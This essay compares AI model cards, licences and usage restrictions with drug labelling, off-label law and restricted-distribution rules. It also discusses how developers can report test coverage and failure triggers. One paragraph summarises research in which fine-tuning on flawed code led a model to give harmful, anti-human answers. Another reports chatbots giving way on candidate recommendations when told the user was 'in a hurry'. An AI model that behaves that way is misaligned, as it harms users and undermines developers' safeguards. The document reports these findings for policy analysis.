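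The chemical assessment is easier, however, because toxicologists can measure much of a substance's danger without knowing how a particular customer will use it. The supplier estimates a level of exposure that should cause no harm, and the customer divides its workers' exposure by that level. If the safe level is 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air and the workers are exposed to 4, the ratio is 0.4, and the risk counts as controlled because the ratio is below 1. A developer can't supply an equivalent number for an AI model, because the model's failure rate changes with the task.

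Car manufacturers have a method that may suit AI better. A company may design a chip for braking systems before it knows which car the chip will go in. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The chip company has to make assumptions about the car, for instance that another circuit will restart the chip within 10 milliseconds if it stops responding. It designs the chip around these assumptions and lists them for the customer. The car manufacturer must check them against its own design. If its circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the manufacturer has to change the circuit, get the chip changed or show that the delay is harmless.

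The supplier thus ties its safety claims to conditions that a customer can check, even for a car designed after the chip went on sale. A drug label is organised around approved uses, so it helps a doctor less in working out which of the trial's conditions an off-label patient fails to meet. An AI developer could write similar assumptions into a model card. OpenAI might state that its accuracy figures for Whisper assume that recordings have no long silences and that a person will compare the transcript with the audio. Nabla's product erased the recordings, so the company could have seen at once that the product broke the second assumption.

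A language model can still fail when every assumption holds, because its developer can't specify its behaviour as precisely as a chip company can specify a chip's. The list of assumptions would help a company decide where to test, but the company would still have to do the testing.

### Can small companies do this?

Answering 488 questions is a lot of work for a bank, let alone for a start-up with five employees. The obvious objection is that small companies will skip the assessment or guess the answers.

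Redo.io's experience suggests that the tests can be cheap to run. At the prices Komarla and Szymanski list, producing the 198 reports needed to compare the 11 configurations would cost about $24, not counting the repeated scoring. It is harder to find people who know what a good answer looks like and to get them to agree. A small company that can afford the computing may have no employment lawyer to decide whether a ranking is fair.

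Small organisations can share some of this work. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models for Germany's public sector, where they had seen officials choose models because of media coverage or the developer's nationality. They used ten German-language datasets to measure how well the models summarise documents, answer questions and identify topics, and they publish the results. No model was best at everything, and larger models were not reliably better. A town council can use the results to choose which models to try, though it would still need to test them on its own letters. A trade association could publish similar tests of recruitment tools or AI scribes.

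The developer should do other work itself rather than leave it to small companies. If 50 scribe companies use the same model, it would be wasteful for each to discover separately that the model invents words during long silences, when the developer could find this out once and tell them all. Teichmann similarly suggests that a small company that fine-tunes a model should test its own narrow use and document the limits, while the original developer does most of the work of improving the model.

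Regulators could also reduce the paperwork for products that can do little harm. Under REACH, a company that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year doesn't have to write the full safety report, but it must still consider the risks and apply suitable controls. For AI, the number of people affected and the seriousness of a mistake would be better criteria for an exemption than the size of the company, because a start-up with five employees could rank a million job applicants. A company that can't afford to test its recruitment tool in every language could test and use it in one at first, and have recruiters read the CVs in other languages.

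## The case for restricting uses by licence, contract and access

A company can skip its risk assessment and sell its product anyway, or read about a dangerous failure in a model card and ignore it. Some people therefore think information is too weak a safeguard for the most dangerous uses. They want developers to prohibit those uses or allow them only for customers who meet certain conditions.

### What the card, the policy and the licence each do

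Chae and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to combine a model card, an acceptable use policy and a licence. Developers would use the card to inform people, the policy to set out what people should not do with the model, and the licence to give those limits legal force.

If a developer reports in the model card that its speech model invents words during long silences, a scribe company can test for this, but the card doesn't oblige it to. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts, and that developers don't generally refer to them in their licences or terms of service.

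The developer could go further and require in its policy that a clinician check every note against the recording. That is a clear standard, but a company that never agreed to the policy may have no legal duty to follow it. If the developer makes the policy part of the licence, a company that breaks the rule can lose its right to use the model. The licence can't replace the card, however, because its terms don't describe the model's trouble with silences.

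### When the licence permits what the policy forbids

Many developers release their models under licences written for open-source software. The most common licence in Chae and colleagues' sample is Apache 2.0, which gives everyone a permanent right to use, change and redistribute the material. It sets a few conditions for passing the material on, but none on what people use it for. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, doesn't accept licences that forbid use in particular fields.

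If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate policy against medical use, the licence still permits the use that the policy forbids. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides the policy. Alibaba has this problem with its Qwen models, most of which it releases under Apache 2.0. A company that used one for a purpose the policy restricts could argue that the licence allowed it and that it never saw the policy. US courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

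Chae and colleagues have drafted a revised version of Apache 2.0 with a use policy attached. The developer could end the licence of anyone who seriously broke the policy. Anyone who passed the model on would have to include the licence, and anyone who changed the model would have to say so in an accompanying card. They take the policy from Meta's terms for Llama 4, which mostly concern deliberate misuse, so a developer that wanted clinicians to check every note would have to add that condition.

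### Can developers enforce their terms?

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many of these licences. A copyright licence permits people to do things that would otherwise infringe copyright. But US copyright law requires a human author, and an automated training process produces a model's parameters. Courts might also see the parameters as purely functional, and so outside copyright. If the developer has no copyright in them, nobody needs its permission to copy them, so threatening to withdraw that permission achieves little.

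Chae and colleagues also think that copyright probably doesn't protect model parameters. Their revised licence covers "intellectual property or other rights" instead of copyright alone, but this wording can't create a right that the developer doesn't have.

A developer could sue for breach of contract instead. But a contract binds only the parties to it, so a company that gets its copy of a model from another company may have agreed to nothing. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying something copyright law doesn't protect. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, even though people were using image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. Meta did send takedown notices for unofficial copies of an early Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread.

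A developer that offers its model through an API can close the account of a customer who breaches its terms. OpenAI did this to a customer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president. But the developer must first notice the breach. Henderson and Lemley report that models readily gave medical, legal and financial advice, although their developers' terms restricted it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers act on breaches. Klyman cites a review of 14 developers, of which 10 disclosed some general details about enforcement. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its policy for generative AI. These findings date from 2024, and developers may have become stricter since. In Klyman's own survey of 30 policies, developers of open-weight models banned an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. He suggests that this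 may be partly because a ban has fewer drawbacks for a developer that can't enforce it.

Chae and colleagues reply that enforcement need not depend on courts. Websites that host models could require people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading, collect reports of violations, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Klyman also expects most companies to comply because they want to avoid legal risk, even when a developer might lose in court.

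This reply is stronger for use-specific failures than for deliberate misuse, because a hospital supplier has a reputation and contracts to lose, whereas someone making fake sexual images may be anonymous. But removing a model from a website would not affect a scribe company that had already downloaded it.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses to forbid. A legislature can also strengthen a private licence. Under California's AI Transparency Act, developers that license certain generative AI systems must require their customers to preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a customer has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the customer must stop using the system. A legislature could protect a safety condition in the same way, for example by requiring scribe companies to keep recordings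 until a clinician has checked the notes.

### Off-label law restricts the seller

An AI developer's acceptable use policy restricts its customers, whereas a drug's list of approved uses restricts the manufacturer. US law generally leaves doctors free to prescribe a drug off-label but limits the uses its manufacturer may promote. AI developers remain largely free to market their models as they like.

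| | Off-label drug use in the US | Typical acceptable use policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Congress and the FDA | The developer |
| The user | Doctors may generally prescribe for unapproved uses | Customers may not use the model for prohibited purposes |
| The seller | The company may not market the drug for unapproved uses | The policy does not limit the developer's marketing |
| Who acts on a breach | The government, against the company | The developer, against the customer |

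Drug companies earn money from off-label prescriptions, which gives them a reason to encourage prescriptions that the evidence doesn't support. AI developers have a similar incentive. A developer could advertise its model's medical knowledge to hospitals while using its usage policy to make the hospitals responsible for any medical use.

Klyman argues that developers use these policies to shift responsibility to users, who are often badly placed to take it on. Under Meta's Llama licences, for example, customers must cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim over their use of the model. General laws against deceptive advertising apply to AI developers, but they don't require a developer to prove to a regulator that its model works in each use before selling it.

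### How the promotion rule works

In the US, a company may not distribute a drug that it intends for an unapproved use, even if the FDA has approved the drug for something else, as the FDA explains in *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025). This rule does not directly ban discussing off-label uses, but the government can use the company's promotional claims as evidence of what it intended. If sales representatives recommend a schizophrenia drug for dementia, for which it is not approved, the FDA can treat dementia as an intended use. The FDA cannot do so merely because the company knows that doctors prescribe the drug for dementia.

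Drug companies have challenged this rule under the US Constitution's free-speech protections. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned a sales representative's conviction. In Vivo's *Off-Label Enforcement, Not Promotion, May See First Changes After Free Speech Ruling* reports that the judges ruled 2–1 that the government could not prosecute manufacturers solely for speech promoting off-label use. The government chose not to appeal, according to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals. In 2015, another judge allowed Amarin to promote an unapproved use of its heart drug Vascepa. Citeline's *Off-Label Unleashed* notes that Amarin's statements had to be truthful and that the court approved disclosures to go with them.

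The rule has survived these defeats. In 2023, a different appeals court largely sided with the government in *United States v. Facteau*, and the FDA now relies on that ruling to defend its approach, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025). But the dispute continues. Steptoe's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA* describes a lawsuit in which a drug company, a doctor and a patient argue that the FDA can't prohibit truthful statements about off-label uses. The FDA also still polices drug promotion in general. Its promotion office posted ten enforcement letters in the first quarter of 2026, according to Covington & Burling's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026).

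The FDA's 2025 guidance describes how a company can give doctors scientific information, such as a journal article, about an unapproved use. If the company follows the guidance's recommendations, the FDA will not treat this alone as evidence of a new intended use. Any study the company shares must be scientifically sound. The company should state that the FDA has not approved the use, and list the relevant warnings and any serious risks it knows of. It should also describe the study's limitations and any sound studies that reached a different conclusion.

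The company should keep all this information apart from its advertising. On its website, for example, the information should have its own page, with no direct link from pages that promote the drug. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Discourages Off-Label Guidance Suits as Challenges To Entire Approval Authority* reports that the FDA describes the guidance as "speech-enabling". However, the FDA lists it as "not for current implementation" until the White House budget office decides on the information the FDA is asking companies to provide.

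### A promotion rule for AI

An equivalent rule for AI would require companies to support their marketing claims with tests in the use they advertise. A company that advertised a model for writing medical notes would have to test it on consultations and check the finished notes, rather than rely on a good transcription score.

The FDA's guidance gives an example of how badly a related result can mislead. Doctors widely believed that treating minor irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would help patients survive. In a controlled trial, the drugs corrected the heartbeats, but patients who took them were two and a half times as likely to die. Similarly, an AI product's benchmark score may improve while the product becomes more dangerous.

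The rule should apply to what a company claims, not to what it knows about its customers. Otherwise, a developer that noticed scribe companies using its API might have to run medical tests or stop serving them, so it would have a good reason not to check how customers use its model. The developer should also be free to share what it knows about untested uses. It could do this on a page separate from its sales material, giving the version studied, the limits of each study and a plain statement that it has not tested the whole task.

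Vague advertising would be harder to regulate. Suppose a developer promises "expert intelligence for every profession". The FDA considers implied claims as well as explicit ones, so a regulator that copied its approach would have to decide whether this slogan promotes the model for medicine. If the rule applied only when a company named a field, companies could avoid it by keeping their slogans general.

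A US law of this kind might also face a harder free-speech challenge than the drug rule does. The FDA can treat promotion as evidence of a separate offence, distributing a drug for an unapproved use. AI developers generally don't need approval for each use, so there is no equivalent offence, and the law would have to restrict the claims themselves. A ban on unsupported or misleading claims would probably be more likely to survive a challenge than a ban on mentioning untested uses, since Amarin won the right to make truthful statements.

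If every advertised use must be tested, some good uses will go unadvertised because they will never earn enough to pay for the tests. Bexis (2026), in *Off-Label Notes*, gives the example of methotrexate, which doctors have used for over 20 years to treat juvenile dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease that affects about three in a million children. The use is still not on the label, and the companies that make cheap generic versions of the drug are not equipped to run the necessary trials.

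Bexis is a lawyer who supports truthful off-label promotion, but the FDA recognises the problem too. In May 2026, it asked for evidence on new uses of approved drugs that no company had a commercial interest in adding to the label. Public bodies could similarly pay to test AI models for uses with small markets, such as scribes for Welsh-speaking patients.

### Restricted drugs and restricted models

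US regulators also control who can prescribe, dispense or receive a few drugs. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. When the FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, it required a restricted distribution programme. Doctors and pharmacies had to register, and women who could become pregnant needed regular pregnancy tests. Doctors could still prescribe thalidomide off-label, and many gave it to cancer patients. The precautions made sense whatever disease the patient had, because the danger to an unborn child was the same.

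Anthropic has restricted access to some of its models because of their hacking ability. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software. It later released Claude Fable for general use, with extra safeguards. Like the thalidomide programme, these controls address a particular known danger. But Anthropic was mainly concerned with what people might do with a very capable model, so an organisation that passed its checks could still build an unreliable medical scribe.

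To prevent use-specific failures, a developer would need to ask about the product as well as the customer. Before supplying a scribe company, it could require test results from real consultations, a contact for safety notices and proof that the company keeps its recordings. It could also set conditions on use. According to Henderson and Lemley, Anthropic's policy in 2024 required a qualified professional to review advice or decisions that directly affected people in high-risk fields. Such a condition is more useful than a ban because it allows the use and specifies a precaution. But a developer can't tell from its API traffic whether a doctor read the scribe's note before signing it, whereas a pharmacist can ask to see a pregnancy test result.

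Restrictions like these also delay or prevent good uses. In 2025 the FDA ended its restricted programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can dangerously reduce white blood cells. It had concluded that the programme was no longer necessary and that ending it would make the drug easier to obtain. An AI developer usually decides on restrictions alone, and may have commercial motives. In Klyman's survey, 22 of the 30 policies barred customers from training other models on the model's output or from building competing services. An outside body should therefore review any restriction that a developer justifies on safety grounds.

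Gated access also stops working once a developer releases a model's parameters, because new users can then get a copy without passing any test.

### What a ban leaves out

Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses related to the operation of "transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" that could cause death or injury. Klyman points out that this could cover a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. The policy didn't define heavy machinery, so the company couldn't be sure whether the ban applied.

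If the company concluded that the ban did apply and chose a different model, it would still not know what had worried Meta. Llama 2 might have confused left and right, dropped the word "not" from instructions or invented commands from background noise. Or Meta might have found no such failure and only wanted to avoid lawsuits. Each possibility would call for a different response, but the company could not tell which was true, and the replacement model could have the same fault.

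A more useful restriction would describe the failure and say what would make the use acceptable. A developer might write this invented entry: "Do not use this model to control machines that can injure people unless a separate system checks every command. In our tests, it dropped the word 'not' from 12 of 1,000 spoken instructions." A robotics company could test its product with instructions such as "do not lower the arm". If the separate system missed even one dangerous command, the company would know what to fix before letting anyone near the robot.

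## Can a developer say anything useful about a use it never tested?

A developer can warn that its model drops the word "not" from spoken instructions only if somebody has tested it on spoken instructions. It has no test results for most of the uses its customers think of. If it can say nothing useful about those uses, finding the failures is left to the downstream company, which can test its own product, and to people who report harm after release. Medicine has faced the same lack of testing, most obviously with drugs given to children.

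### Medicines tested only on adults

*Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* explains that doctors often prescribe off-label to children because companies never tested many drugs on children. One large study of outpatients found that 62% of children's visits included an off-label prescription, according to *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*.

The standard sentence on US labels, that safety and effectiveness in children "have not been established", is accurate but doesn't help a doctor choose a dose for a sick child. Regulators therefore also ask whether the evidence from adults applies to children. US law lets the FDA conclude from adult trials that a drug works in children if the disease takes a similar course in both groups and the drug has similar effects. The company usually still has to study how children's bodies absorb and remove the drug.

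The antibiotic chloramphenicol shows why that extra study matters. It killed bacteria in newborns as it did in adults, but newborns' livers could not clear it fast enough, and in the 1950s some babies died when the drug built up in their bodies. Doctors treating newborns could rely on what they knew from adults about the drug's benefit, but not about its safety.

The FDA also extends warnings from some drugs to related ones. In 2004, it examined 24 trials of nine antidepressants in children and adolescents. About 4% of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, and no patients died by suicide. The FDA required a boxed warning on all antidepressants, including those for which it had no such trials but had good reason to expect similar effects.

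An AI developer can likewise use what it knows about similar models. If its last three speech models invented words during long silences, and it trained the new one in much the same way, it should warn customers about silences before it has tested the new model. It should also say that the warning is based on the older models, so that customers know a test could prove it wrong.

Two US laws aim to get drugs tested in children. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 generally requires a company to study a new drug in children for the use it wants approved, although the FDA can waive this, for instance when children don't get the disease. The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002 instead offers companies six more months of protection from competitors if they carry out studies the FDA asks for.

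Rewarding AI developers for studying untested uses may work better than requiring them to, because a duty to test every known use would discourage them from finding out how their models are used. A reward, such as preference in public contracts, would give developers a reason to look for common untested uses and study them.

### How much harm comes from untested uses

The usual figure for off-label prescribing in the United States is 21% of prescriptions. It comes from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), who used a 2001 survey of office-based doctors to study 160 common drugs. In 73% of the off-label cases, the use had little or no scientific support, so about 15% of all prescriptions for those drugs were for uses without good evidence.

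Papers such as *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* still cite both numbers, although the data are now 25 years old. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* notes that off-label use has rarely been measured comprehensively and that the rate varies with the disease and the treatment. It also cites a study by Berger and colleagues, in which off-label uses made up as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval.

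A use without evidence may still be harmless. To test this, Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who started 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. Their doctors entered the reason for each prescription and the outcome of the treatment in an electronic record, so the researchers could tell which uses were off-label and which ended in an adverse event.

| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 patients per month | Risk compared with approved use, after adjustment |
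|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 times |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 times |

For off-label uses with strong evidence, the adjusted risk was 1.10 times that of approved uses (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.38), which is no clear difference, though a modest one is possible. Doctors may also prescribe off-label more often for patients who are harder to treat, and adjustment can't fully correct for this. Even so, the pattern suggests that the evidence behind a use matters more than whether the use is on the label.

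The same is probably true of AI. A use that the developer hasn't tested may have been studied carefully by three universities, or by nobody. A developer that knows of such studies can help customers a great deal by naming them.

### Failures that recur across tasks

A developer can sometimes predict how its model will fail in a new task when the task depends on an ability the developer has tested elsewhere. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam. The researchers wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and ran them repeatedly to see whether a model that was right once would be right again.

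On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model got credit for a group of question variants only if it was consistently right across all of them and on repeated tries. If a company's product asks a model the same kind of question many times a day, reading only the single-try scores would lead the company to expect more consistent answers than it would get.

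Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues did not test counting stock from photographs of warehouse shelves, but a company that wants to do this can learn from their results that the counts may be inconsistent and that paying for more reasoning probably won't fix them.

It has not learned how often the counts will be wrong. A group of questions got into the exam only if at least one of five models failed its root question in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd to a person. Questions chosen this way reveal a lot about the kinds of mistakes models make, but they can't give a failure rate for warehouse photographs, which nobody chose because models fail on them.

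*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual reasoning, suggests that the company often could not avoid the problem by switching to another developer's model. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Visual perception accounted for 53% of the 8,573 failed attempts that the researchers sorted by cause. Some causes were tied to particular kinds of judgement. When models misjudged what a person could reach, for example, they mostly got size and fit wrong. A developer could pass that on to anyone planning a product that has to judge whether a sofa will go through a door.

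*HumanSightBench* (2026) also supports this, but the best model varies by ability. The eight models first tested all failed 461 of its 2,876 items in each of three runs. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but did worse than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. A company that sorts fruit by ripeness should therefore look up the result for colour rather than the overall ranking. Developers could make this easier by reporting results for each ability, because a customer with an unusual product can often say which abilities the product needs even if nobody has tested it.

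### One model, several sets of answers

Other failures depend on things outside the model: the instructions it receives, the documents it searches, the language of the question and the person asking. Research on the 2026 US midterm elections tested these on an unusually large scale. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the results so far for seven AI products, based on 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the research. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resembled what voters ask.

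In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic had run its own test before the election, with more than 600 questions about candidates, dates and voting procedures. Two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". The two tests used different questions and possibly different versions of Claude, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But the nonprofit measured whether the answers were correct, whereas Anthropic measured how often the models searched, and a model can search the web and still give the wrong deadline.

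Gardner's results also show how much can change while the question stays roughly the same.

- **Language.** When researchers asked about voting in Spanish, 32% of the attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.
- **Documents.** When a question repeated an attack on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4% of the sources cited, and local news rose to 31%.
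- **Time.** In October, the products sharply reduced their use of social media as a source. A company that had checked its sources in September would have had to check them again.

A safeguard can also work for one user and fail for another. McQue's NPR article on the study, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), also reported NPR's own test of five chatbots. According to a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five at first declined to recommend candidates, but most gave way when the testers said that the user was "in a hurry". Four of the five eventually produced lists for a liberal voter and a conservative one, but none did so for an independent. NPR used only a few prompts and three invented voters, so its test doesn't show how often this happens.

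Anthropic objected that the nonprofit had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. That comparison was internal, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Anthropic's objection should worry its business customers more than reassure them, because if it is correct, a company that builds a voter information service on the API gets Claude without some of the protections in Anthropic's own app.

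Anthropic and Meta had already told Proof News, an investigative news outlet, that the election safeguards on their chatbots did not extend to their APIs. A developer can put such a fact on a label without testing any customer's product, because it knows which safeguards it has switched on and where. A short table of safeguards, with one column for the app and another for the API, would be enough.

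A model can do well when tested alone and still be of little help to the people using it. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Some could consult one of three chatbot models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group without the chatbots. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting patients to mention details they have left out. But a developer that had published only the 94.9% figure would have told a hospital very little about how well the model would work in a product for patients.

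### What a score leaves undecided

Even a result for the right task can be hard to use if the developer doesn't report how it ran the test. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that gathers test results from many sources and flags what is missing from each. It covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The two basic settings are the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer.

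A downstream provider needs to know these settings because it will choose its own. If a developer let its model write at length before answering in the test, and a scribe company cuts that writing short to save money, the developer's score may not apply. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model on the same test. On average, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers reported none.

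Scores for one model can also vary widely depending on who runs the test. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, or from about 15 errors per 100 problems to about one. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in just over half of cases. For most models and tests, only one organisation has published a result, so no comparison is possible.

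If developers filled in every field, a hospital could see what a test measured, who ran it and with which settings. It would still have to decide whether 98.9% was good enough for its patients. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave this question out because the answer depends on the use and on local law. They also warn that a complete card doesn't prove a test was good, since a developer can document a poor one thoroughly.

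### How far clean tests reach

If a developer tests an AI scribe on 3,000 recorded consultations and finds no invented medicines, it can estimate an upper limit on how often the scribe invents one by dividing 3 by the number of clean tests, as European drug regulators do. This gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 consultations, with 95% confidence.

Even after the 3,000 tests without an invented medicine, the true rate could still be just below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, nearly 7,000 notes would contain invented medicines across the 7 million visits that Nabla estimated its tool had transcribed.

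The tests must also be independent. A developer could get 3,000 results by running 100 recordings 30 times each. But if the error depends mostly on what is in the recording, such as a long silence, the developer has effectively tested only 100 cases, and the limit is closer to 3%.

More importantly, the limit holds only for the conditions in the sample. If only 60 of the 3,000 recordings came from noisy rooms, the limit for noisy rooms is 3/60, or 5%. A clinic where half of the consultations are noisy could then see failures in up to 2.5% of its notes, even if the scribe never failed in a quiet room. That rate is 25 times the developer's headline figure, but it is still consistent with the 3,000 clean results. If none of the recordings were in Welsh, the tests set no limit for Welsh.

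A developer can avoid misleading anyone by publishing the number of tests for each condition next to the total. The clinic could then see that the figure for noisy rooms comes from 60 recordings.

### A drug stays the same and a model does not

Extrapolating to untested uses works fairly well for drugs because a tablet contains the same substance wherever a doctor prescribes it, and human bodies are broadly alike. Even so, regulators define a use narrowly. In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter points out that the FDA approves a drug only for a particular disease, at a particular dose and frequency, and by a particular route, and a result for an injection doesn't automatically hold for a pill.

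By that standard, an AI test result applies to one version of a model with particular instructions, settings, documents and safeguards. Customers change all of these. Even five things to change, with three options each, would give 243 combinations. Running 3,000 tests on each would take 729,000 tests, and the developer would have to start again with the next version.

Medical devices are closer to AI in this respect. Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen who appears in the same episode, says that very different people use devices in many different situations, and that testing has to reflect this. Regulators sort devices partly by their intended use. Minssen adds that testing of devices that contain AI should continue after they are sold, because an update may make them safer or more dangerous.

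Neither Carpenter nor Minssen discusses general-purpose AI in the episode, and it fits poorly into both of their systems. A regulator can't classify a foundation model by its intended use if it has no specific use. Chad Atalla, a Microsoft scientist, makes this point by comparison with an older kind of AI that identified the colour of a traffic light. Anyone could test that system because its purpose was clear. Atalla wants developers to test a model's basic properties first, and whoever builds a product with it to test it again for that product's users and task.

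In another episode, Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy at Microsoft, finds a similar division in genome editing and nanotechnology. Both have many uses, and testing in those fields covers the technology itself but concentrates more on each application. The risk from nanoparticles, for example, depends on whether a manufacturer puts them into a building material or a medicine. Microsoft has an interest in this arrangement because it spares developers from testing every product. But Microsoft also sells products built on AI models, so it would also do much of the second round of testing.

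Some prediction is possible even when there are too many combinations to test. Drug companies can't test every pair of medicines that a patient might take together, so they look for a mechanism. If a company shows that one liver enzyme clears its drug from the body, it can warn doctors about every medicine that strongly blocks that enzyme, including those it never tested with its drug.

AI developers know far less about why their models fail, but they can often identify what sets a failure off. A warning that a speech model invents words during long silences makes sense to a company that transcribes court hearings, even if the developer found the problem in podcasts. The company knows whether its recordings contain long silences. It can't borrow the failure rate from the podcasts, because hearings may have more silences or longer ones. **A trigger carries over to new uses much better than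 a rate does.**

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that the customer had no intention of changing. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the resulting model's answers were harmful or hostile to humans, whereas the original model gave no such answers. This was an extreme case, as few companies would train a model on sabotaged code. But it means that a developer can't promise that the behaviour it tested will survive a customer's fine-tuning.

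### Statements that a developer can defend

A developer can still make several kinds of statement about a use it has never tested, as long as the evidence supports each one.

| Statement | What the developer needs | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| "We have not tested this task, language or group" | A record of its own tests | Implying that the use is safe, or that it is dangerous |
| "The model fails when the input contains this" | Tests that isolate the trigger in some other task | Giving a failure rate for the new task |
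| "Our earlier models had this fault, and we have not yet checked this one" | Results for closely related models | Presenting the fault as confirmed |
| "We saw no failures in this many tests, under these conditions" | Independent tests, counted separately for each condition | Applying the limit to other conditions |
| "This safeguard works in our app but not through the API" | Knowledge of its own systems | Promising that the safeguard will work in a customer's product |
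| "Other people have studied this use" | A search for their work | Endorsing the use on the strength of a weak study |

The table omits general statements such as "suitable for healthcare" because no set of tests on the model alone could support them. It also omits "use with caution" because that is true of every model and every use.

Here is how a developer might answer a company that wants to count tablets from a pharmacist's photographs. The details are invented. "We have not tested this model on photographs of medicines. It miscounted household objects in 90 of 2,000 photographs, nearly always because objects overlapped. More reasoning time did not help. These results are for version 4.2, without fine-tuning."

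The company shouldn't expect an error rate of 4.5%, since tablets tipped out of a bottle probably overlap more than household objects do. But it knows to try keeping the tablets apart first, perhaps by giving pharmacists a grooved tray. It could then photograph a few thousand trays and compare the model's counts with a counting machine's.

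## Do warnings change what people do with a product?

A developer may warn a pharmacy company that its model miscounts overlapping tablets, but the warning helps only if somebody there reads it and redesigns the tray. Few researchers have tested whether companies act on warnings about AI models, but many have tested whether doctors act on drug warnings, usually by comparing prescriptions before and after a regulator issued one.

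### A boxed warning that changed almost nothing

Cisapride was a heartburn drug that could cause life-threatening heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998, the FDA added to the label's boxed warning that these patients should not take the drug, and the manufacturer sent a letter to health professionals.

Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, studied use of the drug before and after the FDA acted, using records from two managed care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The data covered 24,840 patients who received cisapride in the year before the FDA's action and 22,459 in the year after.

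| Source of records | Users who should not have had cisapride, year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Managed care organisation A | 26% | 24% |
| Managed care organisation B | 30% | 28% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

After the warning, dangerous use of the drug fell by about two patients in every hundred at each of the three sites. It was only slightly less common among patients who started the drug after the warning, so doctors' reluctance to change existing treatment does not fully explain the small drop. The study had no comparison group, but the warning could have had a large effect only if dangerous use would otherwise have risen steeply at all three sites.

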